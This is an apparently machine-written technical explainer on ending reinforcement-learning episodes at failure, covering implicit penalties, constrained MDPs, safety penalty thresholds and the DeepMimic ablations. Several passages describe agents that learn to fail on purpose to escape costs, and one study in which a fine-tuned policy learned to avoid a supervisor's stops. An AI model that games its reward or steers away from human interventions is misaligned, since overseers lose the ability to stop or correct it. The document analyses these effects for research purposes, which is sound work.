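# Ending Reinforcement-Learning Episodes on Failure: Early Termination as Reward Shaping and Safety Constraint

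## What does it mean to end an episode on failure?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Training usually runs in episodes, which are separate attempts at the task. Designers often end an episode early when something goes wrong, such as a simulated body falling over or a car hitting another car. This is called early termination. One reason for it is to avoid wasting computation on simulating a body that is lying on the floor. But the learning algorithm counts no reward after an episode ends, so the agent also loses all the reward it would have received later. This loss acts as a penalty, even though the reward function doesn't include one.

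### A walker that falls

In a simulation of a two-legged walker, time runs in small steps, and at each time step a motor in every joint applies a twisting force. The designer gives a reward of 1 for every time step in which the walker moves forward, and ends the episode as soon as its torso touches the ground.

Researchers use a close relative of this walker as a standard test problem. The *Walker2D* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments, describes a flat figure with seven body parts joined by six hinges. Each step simulates 0.008 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

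The state describes the situation at one step. In Walker2D, the agent receives seventeen numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and the speeds at which all of these and the body's forward position change. The action is the agent's response, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the force at each hinge. A policy is the rule for choosing actions based on the state, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training changes this rule. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action. In Walker2D, it is a bonus of 1 for every step on which the body is still in a healthy posture, plus an amount proportional to forward speed, minus a small penalty for using large forces. The bonus of 1 is a survival bonus, because the walker earns it just by keeping the episode going.

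A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how one state follows another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The learning algorithm does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

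Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A hundred steps of Walker2D take 0.8 seconds, so even a value this close to 1 gives little weight to rewards a few seconds ahead.

The value of a state, written $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its current policy. A walker in mid-stride is in a high-value state, but one pitching forward with both feet behind it is in a low-value state if something bad follows from the fall.

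### The learning target at the last step

Nobody hands the algorithm these values, so it estimates them from experience. Suppose the walker goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ and collects reward $r$ on the way. The algorithm then moves its estimate of $V(s)$ towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

The target combines one real reward with the algorithm's own estimate of everything after it. Researchers call this bootstrapping. If the walker's torso hit the ground on that step, and the fall ended the episode, the target is shorter:

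$$y = r$$

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the two cases as a single rule, with $r$ alone when the environment itself ends the episode and the longer form otherwise. The short form follows from the convention that a finished episode enters an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward forever. The value of that state is zero, so the second term drops out.

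Suppose the estimated value of a stumbling but upright walker is 40 and γ is 0.99. A step that earns a reward of 1 and leaves the walker stumbling has a target of 1 + 39.6 = 40.6. A step that earns the same reward but ends in a fall has a target of 1. The low target reduces the estimated value of the state before the fall, which in turn lowers the target for the state before that. Over many updates, the reduction spreads back to the misstep that led to the fall. The size of the gap between the two targets depends on the rewards, γ and how well the walker already walks.

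Replacing $V(s')$ with zero when the walker falls lowers the target only if $V(s')$ was positive. If the designer had subtracted a point for every step, perhaps to make the walker move faster, $V(s')$ could be negative, and a fall would then raise the target.

Truncation also stops an episode, usually because a time limit has run out, but the algorithm still uses the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, which includes the estimated value of future rewards.

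For years, programmers confused the two kinds of ending. Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, used to return a single flag, "done", for both, and put the reason in a side field that many programmers overlooked. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a popular algorithm handled the distinction correctly. Since version 0.26, the library has returned two flags, "terminated" and "truncated".

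Designers have to choose whether a given failure counts as termination or truncation. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot falling down as an example of termination and a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, however, a car that leaves the road terminates its episode. Both agents cross a boundary, but the designers decided differently about whether future rewards should still count after the crossing. In mjlab, a library for robot learning, the designer writes each ending rule as a true-or-false test, and mjlab's *Terminations* describes a flag that marks the test as a truncation. Without the flag, the test counts as a failure.

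### Falls, collisions and broken limits

The test that ends an episode on failure is the failure condition. Most of the ones in use belong to three families.

Ending an episode when the character falls is widespread in simulated walking. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which teaches animated characters to imitate recorded human motion, ends the episode when certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touch the ground. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* gives a typical rule for collisions, which ends the episode when the car hits another vehicle, an obstacle, a building or a person. Limits are the most varied kind of failure condition, because a designer can set one on any quantity the simulator computes. One MetaDrive environment, in which the car follows a recorded trajectory, ends the episode when the car strays more than a set distance from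 it (4 by default).

The families overlap in practice. Walker2D uses the torso's height and tilt as a proxy for falling, with no test for contact with the ground. An episode ends when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or when the torso tilts more than one radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction. These limits catch most falls, but they would also end the episode of a walker that crouched very low on purpose or jumped too high. The episode also ends if any number in the state stops being finite, which is a fault in the simulation rather than a failure by the walker.

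Many designers assign an explicit termination reward, written $r_e$, to the end of an episode. By default, a crash in MetaDrive's basic environment replaces the ordinary reward for that step with −5. There is no standard amount. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which presents a method for training agents while a recovery controller steps in to prevent failures, lists the reward on the final step for several simulated bodies. A two-legged "cheetah" receives an explicit −1, and a Go1, a four-legged robot, receives 0. A four-legged "ant" still collects its survival bonus of +1 on the step that ends the episode, minus small penalties for force and contact. Failing is still worse for the ant than continuing because it loses the value of the steps that would have followed, which a table of rewards doesn't show.

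### Three effects of one ending

Ending the episode when the walker's torso touches the ground has three effects at once. The walker loses its future reward through the short target. The training data include nothing that happens after a fall, such as lying on the floor or failed and successful attempts to get up. The walker also returns to a starting state, which in Walker2D is upright, with the torso at about 1.25 metres and a small random disturbance. The more often an unskilled walker falls, therefore, the larger the share of its training it spends in the first moments of an episode.

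A single line of code produces all of these effects, but a designer can have some without the others. Suppose the simulation continues after the fall and gives zero reward until time is up. The walker's return is the same as under early termination, but the data now contain hundreds of steps on the floor. If the designer instead codes the fall as a truncation, the data stop and the walker resets, but the target still includes the value of the state it fell into. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses this second arrangement for episodes that a human supervisor halts, so the next state still enters the update.

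Real hardware separates the effects in another way, because returning a physical car to the start line takes time and effort. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) train a one-tenth-scale car on an indoor track where a second controller takes over after each collision, moves the car clear of the wall and returns control within a few seconds. The drive continues after a collision, but standard practice in such systems still sets the collision target to $y = r$, as if the drive had ended. Honda and colleagues call the missing value a "hidden collision penalty". They instead include the value of the state after recovery, discounted by the time lost, so a collision that takes up $L$ steps in total has the target $r + \gamma^L V(s_{\text{recovered}})$. This target accounts for the delay and any collision penalty in the reward function.

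So saying that early termination helped or hurt is ambiguous until we know which effect was responsible. A designer who wants only cleaner data may also introduce a large penalty.

### Writing the limit down as a constraint

There is a more explicit way to tell an agent not to fall. The designer keeps two accounts, one for reward and one for cost, and sets a budget for the second. This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, credit to Altman. For an episode of $H$ steps, with $c_t$ the cost at step $t$ and $C$ the budget, the problem is

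$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] \le C$$

The goal is to find the policy π with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost stays within the budget $C$. If each fall costs 1, each episode can contain at most one fall, and $C$ is 0.05, the walker may fall in one episode out of twenty on average. Because the budget limits only the average, a policy that occasionally falls badly can still satisfy it.

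Ordinary learning algorithms maximise a single sum and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian method gets round this by turning the cost into a deduction from the reward, at a price λ (lambda), the multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big(r_t - \lambda c_t\big)\Big] + \lambda C$$

The inner minimum enforces the constraint. If a policy's average cost exceeds $C$, raising λ lowers the expression without limit, so no such policy can be optimal. If its average cost is below $C$, the minimum is at λ = 0 and nothing is deducted. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if average cost is above $C$ and lowering it if average cost is below. Sun and colleagues repeat a known criticism of the method, that the agent can keep violating the constraint during training.

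The same fall can count in both schemes. *SafeExplorer* compares several algorithms, and for the constrained ones it sets a cost of 1 on every episode that ends in an unhealthy state and no cost on episodes that run out of time. One of these algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, starts λ at 0.001 and then adjusts it. Since the fall also ends the episode, the agent is penalized by λ in addition to losing whatever value the ending removes. MetaDrive also reports a cost of 1 for a crash, separate from the −5 in the reward and the end of the episode.

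Both λ and the lost value act as penalties for falling. The Lagrangian method adjusts λ until the walker keeps to a chosen budget, while the penalty from ending an episode early is the value of the walker's lost future, which changes as the walker improves. How large is that penalty, and does it explain why simulated bodies learn to move faster when a fall ends the episode, or do the cleaner data explain it? How strict should the failure condition be? If the lost value is large enough, can a designer drop the explicit constraint, and would it be better for a violation to end the episode only some of the time? Simulated driving raises a further problem, because real drivers often carry on after a scrape. And since the penalty can have the wrong sign or size, when will an agent learn to fail on purpose, and what will it give up to avoid ever being stopped?

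## How large is the penalty in an early ending?

When a fall takes the walker to state $s'$ and ends the episode, the learning target is $r$ instead of $r + \gamma V(s')$. The implicit penalty is the difference between the two:

$$\text{implicit penalty} = \gamma V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value that $s'$ would have if the episode continued with the same rewards. If the designer adds a termination reward $r_e$, the total loss from ending is $\gamma V(s') - r_e$, which is larger than the implicit penalty when $r_e$ is negative.

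The designer doesn't choose the penalty directly, and it can change a great deal during training. Suppose the walker receives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99. A beginner that would have stayed up for another 20 steps loses about 18 when its episode ends, while an expert that would never have fallen loses 99. The same termination rule therefore imposes a penalty more than five times as large late in training as near the start. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the expert's loss to 999. If the reward were −1 per step instead, the penalty at γ = 0.99 would be −99, so the expert would gain by falling.

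### What would the agent have earned otherwise?

The formula compares an ended episode with one that continues from the same state, so ending an episode adds a large penalty only when the agent could have recovered. A walker that is lying on its back and can't get up will collect little reward even if the simulation keeps running, so $V(s')$ is close to zero and ending the episode adds almost no penalty. The walker still loses the reward it would have collected upright, but the fall causes that loss whether or not the episode ends.

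Honda and colleagues work out the hidden collision penalty for their small car, which can usually recover. If recovery takes $\tau$ steps and the car's value once it is driving again is $V$, the delay alone reduces the return by $(1-\gamma^{\tau})V$. Ending the episode removes all of $V$, so the hidden penalty is the difference, $\gamma^{\tau}V$.

The car makes 20 decisions a second. If $V$ is 50 and γ is 0.99, a three-second recovery should lower the return by about 23, and the hidden penalty adds about 27. For a one-second recovery, the proper reduction is about 9 and the hidden penalty is about 41, so the standard target exaggerates minor collisions more than serious ones.

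An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* isolates the effect of termination. The researchers fine-tuned an existing policy under a supervisor who could stop it. They set the reward for being stopped to zero but still treated each stop as a termination. The policy learned to avoid stops anyway, and its task success rate collapsed.

### A fast gait and a careful gait

Suppose the walker can choose between two gaits. The fast gait earns a reward of 1.0 per step but has a probability $p = 0.001$ of falling on each step. The careful gait earns 0.9 per step and never falls. A fall ends the episode, and no reward follows.

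The fast walker earns 1 now, and with probability $1-p$ it is still upright at the next step with the same prospects as before. Its value therefore satisfies

$$V_{\text{fast}} = 1 + \gamma(1-p)V_{\text{fast}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The careful gait is worth $0.9/(1-\gamma)$.

At γ = 0.99, the fast gait is worth 91.0 and the careful gait 90, so an agent that maximises return will run and occasionally fall. At γ = 0.999, the fast gait is worth about 500 and the careful gait 900. The careful gait has the higher return once γ exceeds about 0.991. A designer who changes the discount factor for another reason, such as making learning more stable, could also change whether the agent learns a gait that risks falling.

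To see why, rearrange the equation for the fast gait:

$$(1-\gamma)V_{\text{fast}} = 1 - p\,\gamma V_{\text{fast}}$$

The last term is the average penalty per step for falling, which is the probability of a fall multiplied by the implicit penalty. It is 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.50 at γ = 0.999. The extra speed adds 0.1 to the reward per step, which is more than the average penalty at γ = 0.99 but less than it at γ = 0.999.

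A termination reward $r_e$ changes the numerator, making the fast gait worth $(1 + p\,r_e)/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. At γ = 0.99, this drops below 90 once $r_e$ is below about −11. A termination reward of −5 would still leave the fast gait ahead, even though its magnitude is five times the reward of 1 per step.

### Adding or subtracting a constant

Now subtract 1 from every reward the walker receives before a fall. The fast gait earns 0 per step and the careful gait −0.1.

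| Rewards per step (fast, careful) | Termination reward | γ | Value of fast gait | Value of careful gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9 | 0 | 0.99 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| 1.0, 0.9 | 0 | 0.999 | 500 | 900 |
| 1.0, 0.9 | −20 | 0.99 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| 0, −0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | −10 |
| 0, −0.1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | −100 |

After the subtraction, the fast gait has the higher value at both discount factors. If episodes never ended, subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward would lower the value of every policy by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, and couldn't change their ranking. When episodes can end, the subtraction applies only to the steps before the end, so a policy that survives longer loses more value. At γ = 0.99, the subtraction lowers the value of the careful gait by 100 but that of the fast gait by only 91.

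The reward after a fall stayed at zero when the other rewards shifted. Zero used to be lower than any reward the walker could earn while upright, but now it equals the highest. If the designer had also assigned −1 to every step after a fall, the two gaits would be worth about −9 and −10, with the same gap between them as at the start.

*Reward Centering* (2024) subtracts the average reward from every reward to make learning more stable, but states that this method does not carry over directly to episodic problems. If every step of an episodic task gives the same reward, centring turns all the rewards into zeros, and every policy becomes equally good. Honda and colleagues can use the method on their car because they treat its drive as never ending, but they have to adjust the subtraction for the length of each recovery so that it shifts every value by the same constant.

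Adding a survival bonus is the same operation in reverse. Starting from rewards of 0 and −0.1, the designer can add a bonus for every step on which the walker is upright. The careful gait has the higher return once the bonus exceeds 1.11 at γ = 0.99, or 0.20 at γ = 0.999. The survival bonus therefore helps determine the penalty for a fall, as $r_e$ does.

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, plotted what happens when the sign is wrong and ending an episode early reduces the total cost. Their task was to balance a motor-driven pendulum upright. The controller had only one adjustable number, θ, so they could plot the average cost for each setting. Each step cost the square of the pendulum's angle plus the square of the motor's force, and a good controller had θ near −0.1. When they ended episodes in which the pendulum tilted more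 than 2 radians, a second attractive setting appeared near θ = 0.5, where the controller drives the pendulum over the limit and incurs no further costs. A learning algorithm that starts nearby could settle there, and in later experiments, trained agents learned to end episodes early by failing in much the same way.

Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest a termination penalty or a survival bonus as a remedy, but the designer has to find the right size for either. They prefer to convert each cost into a reward between 0 and 1, for example by replacing a squared angle $\alpha^2$ with $e^{-\alpha^2}$. No step can then earn less than the zero reward that follows an ending. However, the conversion slowed the optimisation in their pendulum tests.

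Designers still run into this problem. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which covers a robot that moves around and handles objects, uses a softer rule in which a violation multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$, where δ is a probability of termination. Robot designers commonly penalise heavy power use by subtracting from the reward. Under this rule, a violation would shrink that penalty by the same factor as the task reward, so the robot could partly escape the penalty by breaking a limit. The researchers therefore keep every reward term at zero or above and reward low power use instead of penalising high power use.

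Non-negative rewards remove the incentive to end an episode for its own sake, but the agent may still choose to risk failure if doing so brings a higher return, as the fast gait shows with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

### A penalty large enough to guarantee safety

Suppose for now that an action in a given state always has the same result. How bad must failure be for the best policy to always avoid it?

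Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if failure hasn't happened yet but no action can prevent it. For example, a car may be too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. Thomas and colleagues assume that failure follows within $H$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state. For the car, the time it needs to brake to a halt limits $H$.

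Let every reward before failure lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let every step after failure pay $-C$. An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best earn $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pay $C$ forever. An agent that stays safe can at worst earn $r_{\min}$ forever. Safety is the better choice in every case if the worst safe future beats the best unsafe one:

$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

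Solving for $C$ gives the threshold:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, $C$ must exceed 0.106 if failure comes within 10 steps, and 1.73 if it can take 100. The agent receives this penalty on every step after failure, so it is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$ on reaching the failed state, or about 10.6 and 173.

The required penalty grows quickly with $H$ because discounting shrinks the penalty while the agent is still collecting rewards. If the agent could put off an inevitable failure for 1,000 steps, $C$ would have to be about 23,000. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold for 100 steps to 0.105.

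When is zero reward after failure enough, with no explicit penalty at all? Setting $C$ to zero in the inequality gives

$$r_{\min} > r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})$$

Rewards between 0 and 1 fail this test because $r_{\min}$ is 0. But adding a constant to every step, including the steps after failure, doesn't change any ranking, so rewards between 0 and 1 followed by $-C$ are equivalent to rewards between $C$ and $1+C$ followed by zero. A survival bonus can therefore replace the penalty if it is above 0.106 for $H = 10$, or above 1.73 for $H = 100$. Walker2D's bonus of 1 would be enough for $H$ up to 68, or a little over half a second in its time steps, if the rest of the reward stayed between 0 and 1.

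Thomas and colleagues removed the survival bonus from three of their four simulated bodies because it would have put the safety objective into the task reward. The fourth, a two-legged cheetah, failed if its head touched the ground. Their algorithm learned a model of the physics, used it to simulate 10 steps ahead, and recalculated $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. Compared with several safety methods that had no such model, it achieved similar or better returns with far fewer failures. Some failures still occurred during training, because the guarantee covers only an agent that has already found the best policy. When the researchers fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer failures but slower gains in reward.

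Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for a penalty that the agent pays once, on reaching failure. If nothing is random and there is a limit on how long an agent can postpone an inevitable failure, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, wherever safety is still possible. Any larger penalty works too, and leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, since an agent that never fails never pays it. (Sun and colleagues use a related result, for a low enough $r_e$, to replace an explicit constraint.)

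Massiani and colleagues' threshold also grows exponentially with the time to failure. They illustrate this with a robot that loses reward while it drives along a shelf and gains reward while it falls off, until it hits the floor and breaks. With the shelf length, speed and discounting they use in their plots, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for a fall that lasts one unit of time and about 39 for one that lasts three. They conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

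Massiani and colleagues also show that the penalty needed depends on the ordinary reward, using a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the designer rewards the satellite only for reaching the correct orbit and staying there, any penalty above zero is enough. If the designer instead rewards it for being near the right height, whatever its speed, it can collect reward while heading for a crash, and the penalty has to be 111 times the reward for one step. Penalising high speeds also raises the threshold, to 136, because it lowers the reward on some safe routes. Both changes are ordinary ways to guide the agent, but a designer who made one of them and kept the old penalty could lose the guarantee without noticing.

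### When failure is partly a matter of chance

These guarantees depend on the agent being able to avoid the penalty completely. In a random environment, even a cautious agent may sometimes fail and receive the penalty. The agent then trades off the penalty against whatever it can gain by taking a risk.

The fast gait earns 0.1 more reward per step but has a 0.001 chance of falling, so it is better only if a fall loses less than 0.1/0.001 = 100. At γ = 0.99, a fall already loses the careful gait's future return, which is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. A termination reward of −10.9 brings the total loss to 100, so the threshold is about −11.

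A designer could set $r_e$ to −1,000, which would raise the total loss from a fall to about 1,089. The agent would then reject the original fast gait, but it would still accept an equally fast gait that fell less than once in about 10,900 steps. For any finite penalty, the agent would accept a small enough probability of failure in return for a tenth of a point per step.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an untested extension of their threshold to problems with random outcomes, but the algebra does not work. They call an action safe if the agent can keep its probability of ever failing below $p$. After an unsafe action, the probability of failing within $H$ steps is at least $q$, where $q$ can't be greater than $p$. Their formula for $C$ divides by $q\gamma^{H} - p$, which is always negative under these definitions. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive $C$ satisfies the inequality they started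 from. This is because a "safe" action may still lead to failure with a probability close to $p$, so raising $C$ lowers the value of the safe action as well as the unsafe one.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, do find a finite penalty for random problems, but for a weaker goal. They ask for the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve, which may be well above zero. They also use no discounting and assume that every episode eventually ends, either at a goal or in failure. Their reward for failure is

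$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}$$

where $D$ is the longest time that an episode can be expected to last. $K$, which they call controllability and write as $C$, measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of failing. (Read literally, their definition makes $K$ zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so it has to leave out such pairs.)

In the smallest example, each step gives a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. With no randomness and a reward of −1 for failure, the best policy is to walk straight into the unsafe state, because that ends the episode sooner. A failure reward below −2 prevents this. A number $p$, from 0 to 0.5, sets how random the moves are, and $K = 1-2p$. The factor $1/K$ makes the penalty 5 times larger at $p = 0.4$ and 50 times larger at $p = 0.49$. At $p = 0.5$, the agent's choices no longer affect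 whether it fails, so no penalty can help. Below that, the penalty still lets the agent trade the risk of failure against other rewards, but it is large enough that no such trade in that environment is worthwhile. This requires an enormous penalty when two policies differ only slightly in risk.

Penalties that large slow down learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried a range of penalties in a small grid world with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own, and the agent took longer to learn with larger penalties. Their practical algorithm adjusts the penalty during training. It sets the reward for failure to the lowest value the agent has estimated so far minus the highest, so the penalty grows as the gap between the two widens. The implicit penalty of an early ending also grows when the agent expects more future reward, but it isn't adjusted for randomness.

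Some designers will accept a little risk. A constrained problem might allow one fall in twenty episodes, for example. Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty is a poor way to set such a limit. In their example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or take an action that pays a reward and then leads to failure. Under their risk budget, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. With a penalty instead, the agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally good, so a learning algorithm could end up at any of them.

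Massiani and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee holds in problems with randomness. They expect it to extend to cases where the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance, and expect penalties to harm performance where no such safe region exists. To gain some margin against random errors in the agent's actions, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines a sufficient penalty with entropy regularisation, a common addition to the reward that encourages varied actions. An agent close to a cliff has few safe actions, so it can't vary them much without incurring the penalty. In the experiments, the best policies stayed further from failure, in states where many different actions were still safe.

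## Why does early termination help simulated bodies learn to move?

Ending an episode when a simulated body falls penalises the fall and keeps whatever would have followed out of the training data. Either effect could explain why simulated bodies learn faster this way. Current practice was strongly influenced by *DeepMimic*, a 2018 system by Peng and colleagues that trains animated characters to imitate recorded motion. Before *DeepMimic*, researchers already ended episodes when a character's torso touched the ground or a body part dropped below a set height. Peng and colleagues noted that papers often mentioned this rule only in passing, without properly evaluating its effect, so they measured it.

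The rule is still common. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) trains four-legged robots in test environments that all end an episode when any part other than a foot touches the ground. An episode that runs out of time counts as a truncation.

### Learning to copy a backflip

A DeepMimic character learns from a short clip, such as a backflip lasting 1.75 seconds. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely it matches the clip. Joint angles make up 65 per cent of the reward, their turning speeds 10 per cent, the positions of the hands and feet 15 per cent, and the position of the centre of mass 10 per cent. The character makes 30 decisions a second, and a full episode lasts 20 seconds, or 600 steps. If the torso or head touches the ground, the character gets zero reward for the rest of the episode.

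Peng and colleagues claim that this rule has two benefits. It shapes the reward, because a character that falls loses the reward it could still have earned. It also filters the training data. Without the rule, they argue, early training consists mostly of the character "struggling on the ground in vain", and the neural network devotes much of its capacity to modelling states that are useless for the task. They compare this to class imbalance in other kinds of machine learning, where a program trained on thousands of examples of one category and a handful of another learns little about the rare one.

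Suppose a character just starting to learn a backflip falls half a second into every episode, after 15 steps. If the simulation runs for the full 20 seconds, the character spends the other 585 steps on the floor, which is 97.5 per cent of the data. The algorithm updates the policy after every 4,096 steps, so each update would draw on about seven attempts at the backflip. If each episode ended at the fall, each update would draw on about 273.

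Those attempts also start from different poses, because DeepMimic begins each episode with the character posed as it is at a random moment in the clip, a method called reference state initialisation. A character may start upside down in mid-air and practise the landing before it has learned to jump. More resets therefore mean more practice at every stage of the motion. *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge* (2020) makes the same argument for humanoid robots, and suggests that ending long episodes can be useful even when every failure is reversible, because frequent resets make the data more varied.

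### Training without early termination

To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues trained characters without early termination, so every episode ran for 20 seconds. In a separate comparison, they kept early termination but started every episode in the same pose. The scores below are average returns, scaled so that 1 is the highest possible.

| Skill | Both methods | No early termination | Fixed starting pose |
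|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 | 0.730 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 | 0.717 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 | 0.858 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.981 |

Removing early termination cut the score by more than half for the two flips and the spinkick, but barely changed it for walking.

All the policies were tested in the same way, starting from a fixed pose and continuing after a fall. If anything, this favoured the characters trained without early termination, since they could keep collecting reward on the floor and had practised doing so. The large drops were therefore not caused by cutting off their reward during the test.

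Most of the scores come from a single training run. A typical skill took about two days to train on an eight-core computer, so repeating runs was slow, although Peng and colleagues report consistent behaviour when they did. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. Their paper also gives the spinkick a score of 0.748 in another test, where episodes began at random points in the clip and ended at a fall. But without early termination, scores drop by 0.41 to 0.49, which is too much to dismiss as variation between runs.

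The scores also don't capture some differences in behaviour. The character that always started in the same pose scored 0.730 for the backflip but never learned to flip. Instead, it made a small backward hop and stayed on its feet.

### Why lying down can pay

Without early termination, some characters fell over and then mimed the motion while lying on the ground. Most of the reward depends on the joints, so a character on its back can still earn part of it by bending its knees and swinging its arms at the right moments.

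Miming is a local optimum, a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. A character that can't yet land a backflip will end up on the floor whatever it does, and moving its limbs a little more accurately there raises its return immediately. A better jump may not, because it still ends in a fall, and Peng and colleagues note that jumping without being able to land can even lower the return. The algorithm makes small changes that increase the return, so it improves the miming.

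A rough calculation shows how much more a character loses by falling under early termination. DeepMimic uses a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose a skilled character earns 0.8 per step and one miming on the floor earns 0.36, close to the average scores in the table. If both could continue indefinitely, their values would be 16 and 7.2. A skilled character that falls and can't get up therefore loses about 9 without early termination and all 16 with it. The rule matters even more to a beginner. Without early termination, a fall lowers its return by almost nothing, because it was heading for a future worth 7.2 on the floor anyway. With early termination, that future is worth zero, and each extra step off the floor increases the return.

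Peng and colleagues don't explain why walking was the exception, but the likely reason is that even a half-learned walk earns reward. A character that starts in mid-stride and stays up for one second instead of half a second earns nearly twice as much. The algorithm can improve the walk in small steps, each of them rewarded, until it earns almost the maximum. Lying down is never the better option, and once the character stays up, its training data no longer includes time on the floor, even without early termination. A backflip can't be learned this way, because most partial backflips end in a crash.

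### Two explanations for the same result

A designer could change the penalty or the data alone, which gives four possible arrangements:

| | Data stop at the fall | Data continue after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward counts as zero | Early termination | The simulation continues but pays nothing |
| Later reward still counts | The fall is a truncation | No early termination |

The DeepMimic experiment compared early termination with no early termination, which differ both in whether the simulation continues after a fall and in whether the character can still earn reward. Either of the other two arrangements might also have prevented the miming. If the simulation continued but gave no reward, miming would earn nothing, although much of the data would still show the character on the floor. If the fall were treated as a truncation, the character could not practise miming, but falling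 would be penalized only if the value network predicted a low value for the fallen state.

Peng and colleagues tested neither arrangement, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from the data. Other experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time.

### Changing the penalty alone

The pendulum study by Hämäläinen and colleagues examines only returns. The motor's force is the pendulum's angle multiplied by θ, and each point on their plot is the average return over 10 episodes with different starting angles. A learning algorithm that adjusts θ in small steps follows only the local slope of this plot, so an extra hill or valley can trap it.

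Without early termination, the plot had a trap near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. In the version of the task that pays rewards, each step earns

$$e^{-\alpha^2} + e^{-\tau^2}$$

where α is the angle from upright and τ is the motor's force. A pendulum balanced upright with the motor off earns 2 per step. One that hangs motionless earns almost nothing for its angle but still earns 1 for using no force. Over 200 steps it collects about 200 out of a possible 400 for doing nothing. The pendulum is playing the same trick as the character on its back, since part of the reward is available without attempting the task.

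When Hämäläinen and colleagues ended episodes at a tilt of 2.0 radians, a hanging pendulum could no longer collect the reward for using no force, which removed the false optimum of hanging still. When they used costs instead of rewards, the same cutoff created the false optimum near θ = 0.5 described earlier, and a survival bonus removed it. They found the same pattern when they optimised a fixed sequence of motor forces instead of a rule for choosing them.

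These plots involve no learning. The height at each point is the average return of one fixed controller, so the plot would be identical if the simulation continued past 2.0 radians but gave no further reward. The smoother shape therefore comes from the penalty, not the data.

Hämäläinen and colleagues also tested early termination on a body with many joints, a simulated humanoid that had to walk. They ended episodes when any part other than the feet touched the ground. They controlled the humanoid with either a fixed sequence of actions, which takes 585 numbers for one second of movement and 5,850 for ten, or a neural network with more than two million adjustable numbers. The return can't be plotted over that many variables, so they started from the best solution they had found, chose two random directions, and plotted the return for small changes along each. With early termination, these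 slices had fewer local optima for both kinds of controller.

This is good evidence that the penalty can remove traps, but weaker evidence that it speeds up learning. Hämäläinen and colleagues describe their slices as better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out, so there may be difficulties in other directions even when a slice is smooth. In the pendulum, early termination made little difference to how quickly an algorithm found good sequences of forces. On the humanoid, they compared the speed of different optimisation methods but did not test the effect of early termination separately.

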